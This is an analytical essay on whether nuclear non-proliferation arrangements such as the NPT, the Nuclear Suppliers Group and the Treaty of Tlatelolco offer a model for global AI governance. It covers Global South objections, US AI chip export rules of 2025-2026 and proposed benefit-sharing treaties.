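The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui went further than any of these governments. In his 1979 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he argued that leading African states should seek nuclear weapons to frighten the great powers into giving up theirs. He reasoned that those powers had learned to live with one another's bombs but would not tolerate bombs in the Third World. Events partly tested this idea in 1998, when India and Pakistan detonated nuclear devices. The established powers imposed sanctions and later came to terms with both countries, but they did not disarm. African governments chose the opposite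 course and in 1996 opened a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of the continent.

In a 2001 article, the postcolonial scholar and political scientist Shampa Biswas argued that "nuclear apartheid", a phrase used by the treaty's critics, points to a real racial hierarchy in who counts as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons. But she also thought that India's Hindu nationalist government used the phrase to present a deeply divided country as one wronged people. Her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014) argues that the non-proliferation regime helps make the weapons attractive by treating them as the mark of a great power. Similarly, if AI rules made frontier models a status symbol, governments with little practical need for one might still want one.

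### Commentators who name the treaty

Patil, a researcher at the Observer Research Foundation in India, made one of the plainest comparisons in December 2023, when India hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly wealthy states. In *Ayes to AI, but with eyes open*, he wrote that India was stressing the Global South's concerns in order to avoid "AI Colonialism". He called this a lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which in his view had excluded the Global South and promoted "nuclear apartheid". "Excluded" is the wrong word for most of these countries, since nearly all of them are parties to the treaty, but they lack the status of nuclear-weapon state, which it gives to only five states.

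A paper presented at the British International Studies Association's conference in June 2025 argues that the NPT is the wrong precedent altogether. *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives three reasons:

- A small group of advanced states could control nuclear technology, whereas AI is decentralised, and developers can train sophisticated systems on chips that are nearly ten years old.
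- States negotiated the NPT during decolonisation, "with much of the Global South forcefully silenced", and African voices in particular went unheard. Today's chip industry needs African minerals, so governments can't ignore Africa again.
- The NPT depended on a promise of disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states have not fulfilled, and countries that distrust the West will not accept another empty promise.

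The third reason is the strongest. The second is reasonable but overstated. Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Nigeria all had seats on the committee that negotiated the treaty, although the United States and the Soviet Union chaired it jointly and wrote the main drafts, and much of southern Africa was still under colonial or white minority rule. African governments may have less leverage over chips than the paper suggests, because China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some chips. Older hardware can train useful systems, but frontier models still need very large numbers of recent chips.

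*India's AI Gambit*, an essay by the Indian strategist Sundeep Waslekar in Founding Fuel, responds to this complaint by proposing that India rally the Global South behind a worldwide cap on compute. The cap would limit any single training run to 10²⁸ operations, which the essay says is 100,000 times what India's language models were using. It could last ten years, with reviews every five. The essay calls this an "inverse" NPT because it would restrain the leading countries and leave the others room to catch up.

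A single compute cap for all countries would avoid India's old objection to the nuclear treaty, because no country would gain special status by reaching the frontier before a certain date. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a cap that looked safe when governments agreed on it could allow a dangerous model well before the first review.

### The treaty as a model

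Other Southern writers want something like the NPT for AI. In *Global AI framework*, a March column in India's Pioneer, Srivastav (2025) recommends a body that combines features of the NPT and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Like the NPT, it would limit destructive uses while sharing technology, and like the IPCC, it would conduct joint scientific assessments. Srivastav, an Indian railway official writing in a personal capacity, concedes that wealthier nations often dominate both the nuclear and the climate agenda, and proposes giving developing countries "a real seat at the table" in the new body.

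*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, is more favourable to the nuclear precedent. It describes the NPT and its inspectors as part of a system that "has stood the test of time", although it describes current prospects as less promising. It predicts that AI control will begin the way nuclear control did, with the two leading powers, and suggests that they will probably have to be about equal in strength first. That sequence may be realistic, but many critics of the NPT object to it, since countries that join later would find the main terms already settled.

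Latin America has a nuclear precedent that avoids this problem. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, calls the Treaty of Tlatelolco a viable alternative to "today's faltering nuclear architecture". Latin American governments opened the treaty for signature in 1967, a year before the NPT, and it bans nuclear weapons from every country in the region on the same terms. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states have ratified a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against its members. Anduiza is writing about keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, so applying the precedent to AI rules in general is an inference. The treaty does show that developing countries can write a strict rule without creating a privileged group, although none of its members had nuclear weapons to give up.

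The Kubernein Initiative (2025), an Indian research group, doubts that governments can agree on a comprehensive AI framework. It argues that the NPT defined precisely what it regulated, while AI is too broad and changes too fast for that. But the NPT never defines a nuclear weapon. Inspectors manage without a definition because they can measure uranium and plutonium. For an AI treaty, deciding what inspectors would measure is harder than defining AI.

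### Commentators who do not name it

In several other pieces, readers have to infer the parallel with the NPT. Ahmad draws on the Symington and Pressler amendments, American laws under which Washington cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme. He concludes that the United States "leased" its expertise rather than sharing it, and he fears that Pakistani universities will hold AI on similar terms. He criticises American policy and law. The NPT would be an odd target for him, since Pakistan never joined it.

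An editorial in The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, uses similar language about Indian and Emirati AI projects. It favours infrastructure that lets countries govern their own technological futures "rather than simply licensing them from abroad". The Gulf states have money to build such infrastructure, so the editorial partly advertises what they can offer poorer countries. *The Great AI Race* (Pant, 2026) compares AI with Cold War nuclear technology as a field of competition between states, not as the subject of a treaty.

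*Ahimsa against extinction*, Ajay Kumar's October 2026 column in Business Standard, takes the risk of human extinction seriously and calls for India to write strict rules of its own, with heavier testing as AI systems become more capable. Kumar likens these thresholds to safety requirements for nuclear material. Readers could easily mistake the comparison for a complaint because he also writes that the United States and China "cannot write the rules for everyone", but he objects to who makes the rules and wants the rules themselves to be tougher.

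The Indian foreign policy analyst C. Raja Mohan draws a lesson from India's nuclear history that is nearly the opposite of Patil's. In *The Bhabha Blueprint* (2026), he expects non-proliferation norms and export controls to multiply, and says India cannot overcome the rivalry between Washington and Beijing "through moral exhortation alone". In December 2023 he had argued that disarmament idealism kept India from thinking clearly about nuclear weapons, and that on AI India should build up its own industry and work closely with the United States. Singh had similarly admitted in 1998 that India's moralistic policy had brought it little except resentment. On this view, calling the treaty apartheid may be fair, but doing so did not change the treaty.

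### Three claims in one comparison

Commentators who compare control of AI to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) usually claim that AI rules would be unequal, that unrepresentative people would write them, and that safety would be a pretext. Each claim can be true without the others, and they need different evidence. Vijayakumar, in a paper for RIS, a policy institute in New Delhi, also mixes complaints about content and process by sorting the Global South's fears about AI into extractivism, exclusion, ethnocentrism and enforcement.

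A critic can usually establish inequality from the text of a rule. If a treaty allowed only companies that had trained a model above some threshold before 2027 to continue, it would repeat the NPT's cut-off almost exactly. If it instead required every developer above the threshold, in any country, to pass the same safety tests, permission would depend on conduct. Such a rule might still favour rich countries, because a new company in Nairobi would find the tests harder to afford than Google would. To show this, a critic would also need evidence about costs and about who had obtained permission.

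The evidence for the claim about rule-makers comes from membership lists, drafts and amendments. A UN advisory body compared seven international AI initiatives in 2024 and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour et al., 2025) argues that governance is not truly global unless young people from the Global South are actively involved. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), a South Centre paper, warns that diverging American and European approaches could marginalize developing countries because they lack infrastructure, money and technical staff. A country with a seat in a UN meeting will still be on the margins if nobody in its delegation can assess the draft.

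The UN meetings also do not decide what companies build. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that most of the world has little say in how AI is "built, tested, and governed". Diplomats normally deal only with the governing. Representation is therefore a larger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons in 1968, when governments owned the weapons they were negotiating about.

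The charge of pretext is the hardest to prove because it concerns motives. Useful evidence would show whether the governments that impose a limit accept it themselves, enforce it against friends, and relax it when the danger falls or when somebody pays. Singh had some evidence of this kind. He accused the United States of denying in the 1980s, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, that Pakistan had crossed the nuclear threshold. Ahmad points to American chip rules that Washington tightened and then relaxed in return for a share of the sales. A fee does not make a chip safer, which suggests that safety was not the only motive.

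A danger can still be real even when governments enforce the rules against it selectively. The United States overlooked Pakistan's bomb for political reasons, but the bomb was real. A government can want a commercial advantage and also be right that a technology is dangerous, in which case the remedy is to apply the rule consistently.

### What states without the weapon gain

The best defence of the NPT's inequality is that the treaty also protects the states that renounced the bomb. Graham and Shaw (1998) say the treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995 partly because of the view that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security. Thomas Graham led the American campaign for the extension, so he was not neutral, but more than 100 states sponsored it, many of them developing countries.

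Arithmetic explains part of the appeal. With *n* nuclear-armed states, the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war is:

pairs = *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Five nuclear-armed states form 10 pairs that could go to war with each other. Twenty-five, the highest number Kennedy warned of in 1963, would form 300. Many of these pairs, like Britain and France, would never come close to war, but each new arsenal would still add chances for accident and theft. A country such as Peru would be safest if no one had nuclear weapons, less safe with five nuclear-armed states, and probably least safe with twenty-five.

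Critics of the NPT compare a world with five nuclear-armed states to a world with none, while its defenders compare it to a world with twenty-five. The defenders' comparison seems more realistic for 1968, because none of the five was about to disarm. But the five had themselves ruled out the better option. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he will return the child only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper is in no position to recommend it. Similarly, the risk of more nuclear-armed states gives Peru a good reason to stay in the NPT, but it is a poor argument for a nuclear-weapon state to use when asked about disarmament.

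Some Southern writers already make this defence for AI. In the version of the essay published by NatStrat, an Indian research centre, Waslekar says that rules against misuse are in India's own interest because terrorists could use some models to make chemical or biological weapons. The case may be even stronger for Africa. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, find that the continent is more exposed to AI's harms but has limited infrastructure and influence. That exposure is a reason to want effective limits, even ones others proposed, though the continent's limited influence also supports the demand for representation.

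The defence has two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, most countries can go without nuclear weapons with little effect on daily life, but a country without advanced AI may lose medical tools, productivity and protection against cyberattacks. A fair rule would therefore have to cover as little as possible beyond the dangerous capabilities. Second, keeping newcomers out does not restrain the companies already at the frontier. If one of them loses control of a system, Peru could suffer as much as the United States. A government that accepts limits on its own developers for safety has the same reason to insist on limits for American and Chinese ones.

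## Do limits on AI chips and models work like nuclear supply controls?

The countries that sell AI chips write the rules of sale, as sellers of nuclear technology have done since the 1970s, and most buyers have no vote. But the United States aims its chip controls mainly at China, and most poor countries would run out of money or electricity before they could use enough chips to need a licence. AI controls are also easier to get around. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and inspectors can trace, whereas anyone who obtains the weights of an AI model (its trained parameters) can copy them.

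### A club of suppliers

The NPT requires safeguards on nuclear exports but does not list which equipment requires them. In 1971 a group of exporting countries, later known as the Zangger Committee after its first chairman, began meeting privately in Vienna to decide what should be covered. In 1974 it published a "trigger list" of items that members would sell to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty only under safeguards, according to the United Nations Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995).

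India's nuclear test that May convinced the United States that this was not enough. The United States had supplied heavy water for India's Canadian reactor, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role* (2014) recounts that Kissinger chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states over a large public conference. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. France had refused to sign the NPT, and its officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves", but it joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. Iran, which had joined the treaty and was planning a large nuclear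 programme, was not invited, which annoyed the Shah.

The group's guidelines, public since 1978, require more of buyers than the treaty does. A buyer must guard its material against theft and accept safeguards on any plant it builds with know-how gained from a purchase. Members should also take special care when selling enrichment or reprocessing plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had used ordinary industrial equipment in a secret weapons programme. The group responded in 1992 by adding 67 categories of dual-use goods to its controls, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. It also made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales, so a buyer had to open all its nuclear activities to inspectors, including any it had developed without help.

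Developing countries saw the guidelines as a second layer of rules they had never negotiated. The United Nations Secretariat reports that they largely accepted the Zangger list as an explanation of Article III, but thought the NSG had gone beyond the treaty and exaggerated the danger of peaceful technology. They also objected to informal groups setting the terms of trade without the buyers, much as the G77 now objects to limits on the flow of AI technology. An IAEA committee tried to bring buyers and sellers together after 1980, but it was inactive by 1995. Uganda repeated the complaint at the UN in October 2025 in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), which maintains that non-proliferation policies should not undermine states' right to acquire nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

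The suppliers reply that buyers benefit too, because governments sell more freely when they trust that nobody will divert the goods. NTI finds that members have refused controlled items to few NPT parties, and that nearly all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is good evidence against the charge of a general blockade, but it does not count purchases that countries never attempted because they expected a refusal. The group has also become less exclusive. Its 48 members include China and Mexico, as well as Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which have all chaired it in recent years.

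### India's exclusion and exemption

The 1992 condition shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its weapons programme to inspectors. The guidelines are voluntary, and a few sales continued. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* notes that Russia shipped fuel to India in 2001, although 32 of the 34 members had declared that this would contradict Russia's commitments.

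On 6 September 2008 the group, by then with 45 members, exempted India. The United States had pressed for this because it wanted a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted strict conditions, but India refused them. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni 2008) explains that the decision does not require trade to stop if India tests another weapon. The decision does refer to India's promises, including promises to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on tests.

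In *Missed Opportunity* (2008), Squassoni, then at the Carnegie Endowment, called the exemption a "serious blow" to the non-proliferation regime. Countries such as Indonesia had renounced nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection in order to trade, but India now got most of the same trade while keeping its weapons. Developing countries in the treaty had already complained in the 1990s that suppliers did too little to favour them over countries outside it. The exemption did bring under inspection Indian reactors that had previously been outside it. But Pakistan received no similar exemption, so the decision looked like a favour to a large market and a useful partner.

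India has sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016 but still cannot vote on its guidelines. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, lists the consensus rule and China's opposition among the obstacles. China argues that members should belong to the NPT, and the consensus rule, which reassured France in 1975, now allows it to keep India out. Pakistan has also applied. Batool's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* proposes clear entry rules for countries outside the treaty and fair access to nuclear energy for developing countries that are vulnerable to climate change.

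### The American chip rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, it expanded the controls with what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule required licences worldwide for the most advanced chips and controlled the weights of closed AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's stated aim as giving access to destinations that accepted security conditions.

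The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, among them Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Everyone else, from India, Brazil and Kenya to Switzerland and Singapore, faced a national cap for 2025 to 2027. American officials set the cap in a unit called total processing performance (TPP):

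TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap of 790 million therefore allowed a country about 50,000 H100s. Some approved companies and governments could exceed the cap, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

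The caps never applied. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner countries. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The delay caused confusion. Quartz (2026) reports on whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's best chips without the required licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the licences, reminded exporters that a company based in China needs one wherever it operates. According to BIS (2026), this requirement predates the Diffusion Rule.

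The rule of 19 November 2026 closes another gap, which let Chinese companies use chips without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several that work as one. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

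A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips amid Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the bureau found an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in those countries. The rule also restores an older licence requirement for several dozen countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Pakistan.

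| Buyer | January 2025 rule (caps never applied) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| German company | Almost free access | No licence, unless the chips will serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
| Indian or Kenyan company | National cap; small orders exempt | Same as a German company |
| Thai or Brazilian company | National cap; small orders exempt | Licence |
| American cloud company in Thailand | Limit on its share of chips in any one such country | No destination licence, but the exporter must report the sale |
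| Company based in China | Licence, normally refused | Licence, including for chips that it rents abroad above the threshold |

India and Kenya were therefore better off in late 2026 than under the January 2025 plan, while Thailand and Brazil lost the exemption for small orders. The new exclusion for American companies is most likely to remind developing countries of Kissinger's club. According to an unnamed industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google could gain an advantage in Thailand. Thai operators would have to investigate who owns their customers and whether those customers pass on the computing power, and some projects might be delayed. A nuclear buyer can satisfy the NSG's main condition by admitting international inspectors, but a Thai company cannot qualify for the exclusion through good conduct because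 eligibility depends on where the buyer or its parent company is based.

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to evade existing restrictions. The timing suggests other motives as well, since Washington issued the rule as President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), also describes the Commerce Department as under pressure over smuggling. Ten months earlier, the same department had made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials had previously presumed they would refuse applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but would now consider them case by case, under conditions that included testing in the United States.

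*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore's government responded to the new rule by saying it does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. The government was reviewing the details with American officials, who had already made the decision. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has to persuade 48 governments before it changes a guideline, but the United States can change the chip rules alone, and it made major changes four times between January 2025 and November 2026. For a country planning a data centre that will take two years to build, that unpredictability may be as harmful as the rules themselves.

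### Licences, money and electricity

For most poor countries, money, power and engineers are bigger obstacles than licences. Under the 2025 rule, the strictest version of the American plan, a university in Malawi could have ordered about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $50 million, and with their servers and cooling they would have needed more than 2 megawatts of steady power. The university would also have needed engineers to run them. Countries in the UN's lowest tier of AI capacity are short of both power and engineers, regardless of US export rules.

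Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, an analysis for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research organisation, argues that high public debt leaves governments in much of the developing world little room for expensive AI industrial policies. These governments also often measure the full costs poorly. Grigorian thinks they can still adopt AI by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use the technology productively. If Grigorian is right, heavily indebted countries have more to gain from these reforms than from a change in American export law.

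The chip rules matter much more to middle-income countries that want to host data centres. Malaysia and Thailand have land, power and foreign investors, and Chinese companies are among their customers. These countries have a real grievance about losing business in a contest between two larger powers. India's nuclear grievance was different, because suppliers made their rules in response to India's own nuclear test.

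### Uranium, chips and weights

Nuclear controls work because a bomb needs a material that is hard to make. The IAEA plans its inspections around "significant quantities" of this material, which are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (Kamel 2024, *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*). These amounts stay much the same from year to year, but Kamel notes that an equivalent amount of compute would keep changing as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 9,000 chips to train this year would take 1,000 in two years.

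AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that suppliers can't withhold any AI input the way they can withhold enriched uranium. Chips come closest, because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced ones with machines that depend on the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers have moved many advanced chips into China. Customers on another continent can also use chips over the internet, which isn't possible with enriched uranium.

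Model weights are even harder to control. When the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, Pakistan still needed years to build the centrifuges and enrich the uranium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights already has the finished product. Running the model takes some hardware, though much less than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 13 H100 chips. Those chips cost about $400,000 in total and are easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

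The November 2026 rule removed the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights, so companies now largely decide who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations, and most of the partners it named were large American companies. A bank in Lagos benefits when Microsoft uses such a model to repair Windows, but nobody checks the software the bank wrote itself. Access may narrow further. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Buyers had no vote in the NSG either, but it published its guidelines and governments had a forum to contest them, whereas a ministry that a company turns down has no comparable place to complain.

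Open-weight models limit what companies can achieve by withholding their own. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The estimates measure different abilities, so both may be right. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies have not released, so the gap with the best existing models is probably larger. Even so, a developing country or a criminal can usually download a model close to the best of a few months earlier, a situation nuclear suppliers never faced.

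### Does denial slow a country down?

AI Frontiers argues that export controls give the country imposing them a temporary advantage and give everyone else a reason to develop substitutes. India's nuclear industry shows both effects. After the 1974 test, Canada ended its cooperation, and India developed the Canadian reactor design by itself, learned to make heavy water, and had more than a dozen home-built reactors by 2008. American officials had foreseen this. The diplomat George Vest wrote in an assessment of the 1975 guidelines that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development of nuclear weapons capabilities, according to the National Security Archive.

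But self-reliance was slow and expensive. In the 1980s India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it reached less than 3,000. Problems with money and management also contributed, but by 2008 a uranium shortage had left its reactors running at about half their capacity. Imports after the exemption eased the shortage. The controls held back India's electricity more than its weapons, because a bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, while even a small reactor of the Indian type uses tens of tonnes of uranium a year. Chip controls could similarly hold back ordinary use of AI more than misuse, because serving an AI system to millions of people takes many chips, while a small group misusing a downloaded model needs few.

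China's experience is more recent and harder to interpret. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese chipmakers still lack ASML's most advanced machines. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it suggests that restricting access to chips can significantly delay AI development.

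But the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. In 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with a phone that contained an advanced Chinese-made chip. Beijing set up a chip investment fund of about $47 billion in 2024, and the following year it discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's products. Chinese developers narrowed the gap to three months partly by using Nvidia chips that they had bought before the bans, smuggled or rented abroad. The gap therefore shows that the controls leaked, but it is weak evidence of what tight controls would do. The November rule will be a better test if the United States enforces it.

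When India and China were denied technology, they could build their own industries because they had large economies, many engineers and governments willing to spend for decades. Thailand or Kenya could not do the same with advanced chips. They could buy from China if it had enough to sell, as Pakistan bought Chinese reactors, but in May 2025 the United States warned that using Huawei's AI chips could violate its export rules. The controls may affect most developing countries mainly through the models they download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so if the rules slow Moonshot down, a Nairobi start-up that builds on its Kimi models will wait longer for the next version, even though the start-up never needed a licence.

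## Could a treaty trade limits on dangerous AI for access to its benefits?

Governments could write such a treaty, and researchers have already drafted large parts of one. But these drafts specify the duties of countries without frontier AI much more precisely than the benefits those countries would get. An AI bargain would also be harder to keep than the nuclear one, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling and because the same model may be useful to both a clinic and an attacker.

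### From a grand bargain to a treaty text

Kamel's 2024 brief outlines a "grand bargain" in which governments would cap computing power and control exports of sensitive components, in return for transparency and a plan to share the benefits. Kamel also asks for training data that represents the world fairly, which matters to countries whose languages AI models handle badly. However, the brief's account of the nuclear bargain mentions peaceful technology but omits disarmament, which many developing countries consider part of the deal. The brief also leaves open whose computing power governments would cap. A cap on every country would restrain the United States and China, while a cap on importers alone would repeat the NPT's division between nuclear-weapon states and all others.

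*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes such an exchange in more detail. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. Those that stood to gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Together, members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights away from non-member countries.

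Recipients could choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries "in the driver's seat" when members define the benefits, and acknowledges that some in the Global South think the IAEA's programmes fell short. The United States and its democratic allies would be the core members because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and models. This would be a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, but a minor one to the United States, whose companies design them.

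*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a scheme that borrows from the NPT's ban on nuclear sales without safeguards. An international AI agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This might suit Thailand or Brazil better than the American licences of November 2026, because a country could qualify through its own conduct. But Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China. Belfield also accepts that critics could call the scheme unfair, as they do the NPT, for allowing only some countries to have a dangerous capability.

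The most detailed plan is a full treaty text by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, an American organisation, warns that superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations in every member country, including the United States and China, potentially for decades. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

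Other countries would mainly gain permission to use AI under supervision. Members could normally buy AI chips, keep running existing models and build specialised systems for fields such as medicine, while non-members would normally get no chips. But these members would have little say, because a council made up at first of only the United States and China would run the agreement, and both would have to consent before any member bought equipment for making AI chips. By Waslekar's figures, India's language models used about 10²³ operations, so an Indian developer would need permission from Washington and Beijing to train another. Scher and colleagues liken their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members, many of them developing countries.

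Research on benefit-sharing covers what countries could receive, whether or not a treaty limits AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the British research centre GovAI, defines the term as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. In a summary of that report, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources to develop AI, access to finished systems, and profits. A country that receives chips can build its own systems, one that receives access depends on a supplier, and one that receives money can spend it on something else. A treaty that promised "benefits" without specifying the form would let suppliers choose whichever cost them least.

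### What is the nuclear comparison good for?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for material in English, and then followed up the references. The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early control of a new technology.** Some studies look at the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments discussed international control.
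- **Rivalry between powers.** Others adapt ideas such as deterrence. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", relies on rivals' ability to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.
- **International institutions and agreements.** This group includes proposals for an "IAEA for AI", along with many doubts about them.
- **Safety rules at home.** Nuclear regulators and liability laws serve as models for licensing AI, reporting accidents and paying for damage.

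Hatz mainly finds that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. Researchers can use the comparison to describe strategic problems precisely and to learn from policies that failed. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. The lessons from failed policies are the most relevant to a bargain with developing countries. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. O'Keefe's plan, with its core of American allies, is open to the same objection.

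The review also covers a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+", which would allow advanced AI to spread in a limited way, with norms for its use and a system for sharing benefits. They accept that any club of advanced states could deepen global inequality. Hatz's selection somewhat favours the nuclear comparison, because it included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case. Even if the comparison helps scholars think, it may not give diplomats a workable treaty.

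Critics doubt that nuclear governance offers a model for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, point out that bombs need special materials, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software with many uses, so they prefer staged approval of products, as with medicines, and a scientific panel like the one on climate change. They also saw no hard scientific evidence then of catastrophic risk from AI. That objection is somewhat weaker now that staff at leading companies doubt whether their own strongest models are safe to release.

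AI Frontiers adds that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a serious problem for a bargain, since a government can promise never to build a bomb, but there is no obvious point at which a promise not to build "advanced AI" would start to apply. The essay recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies would avoid creating two classes of state, but agreed standards alone would not stop a government determined to build something dangerous.

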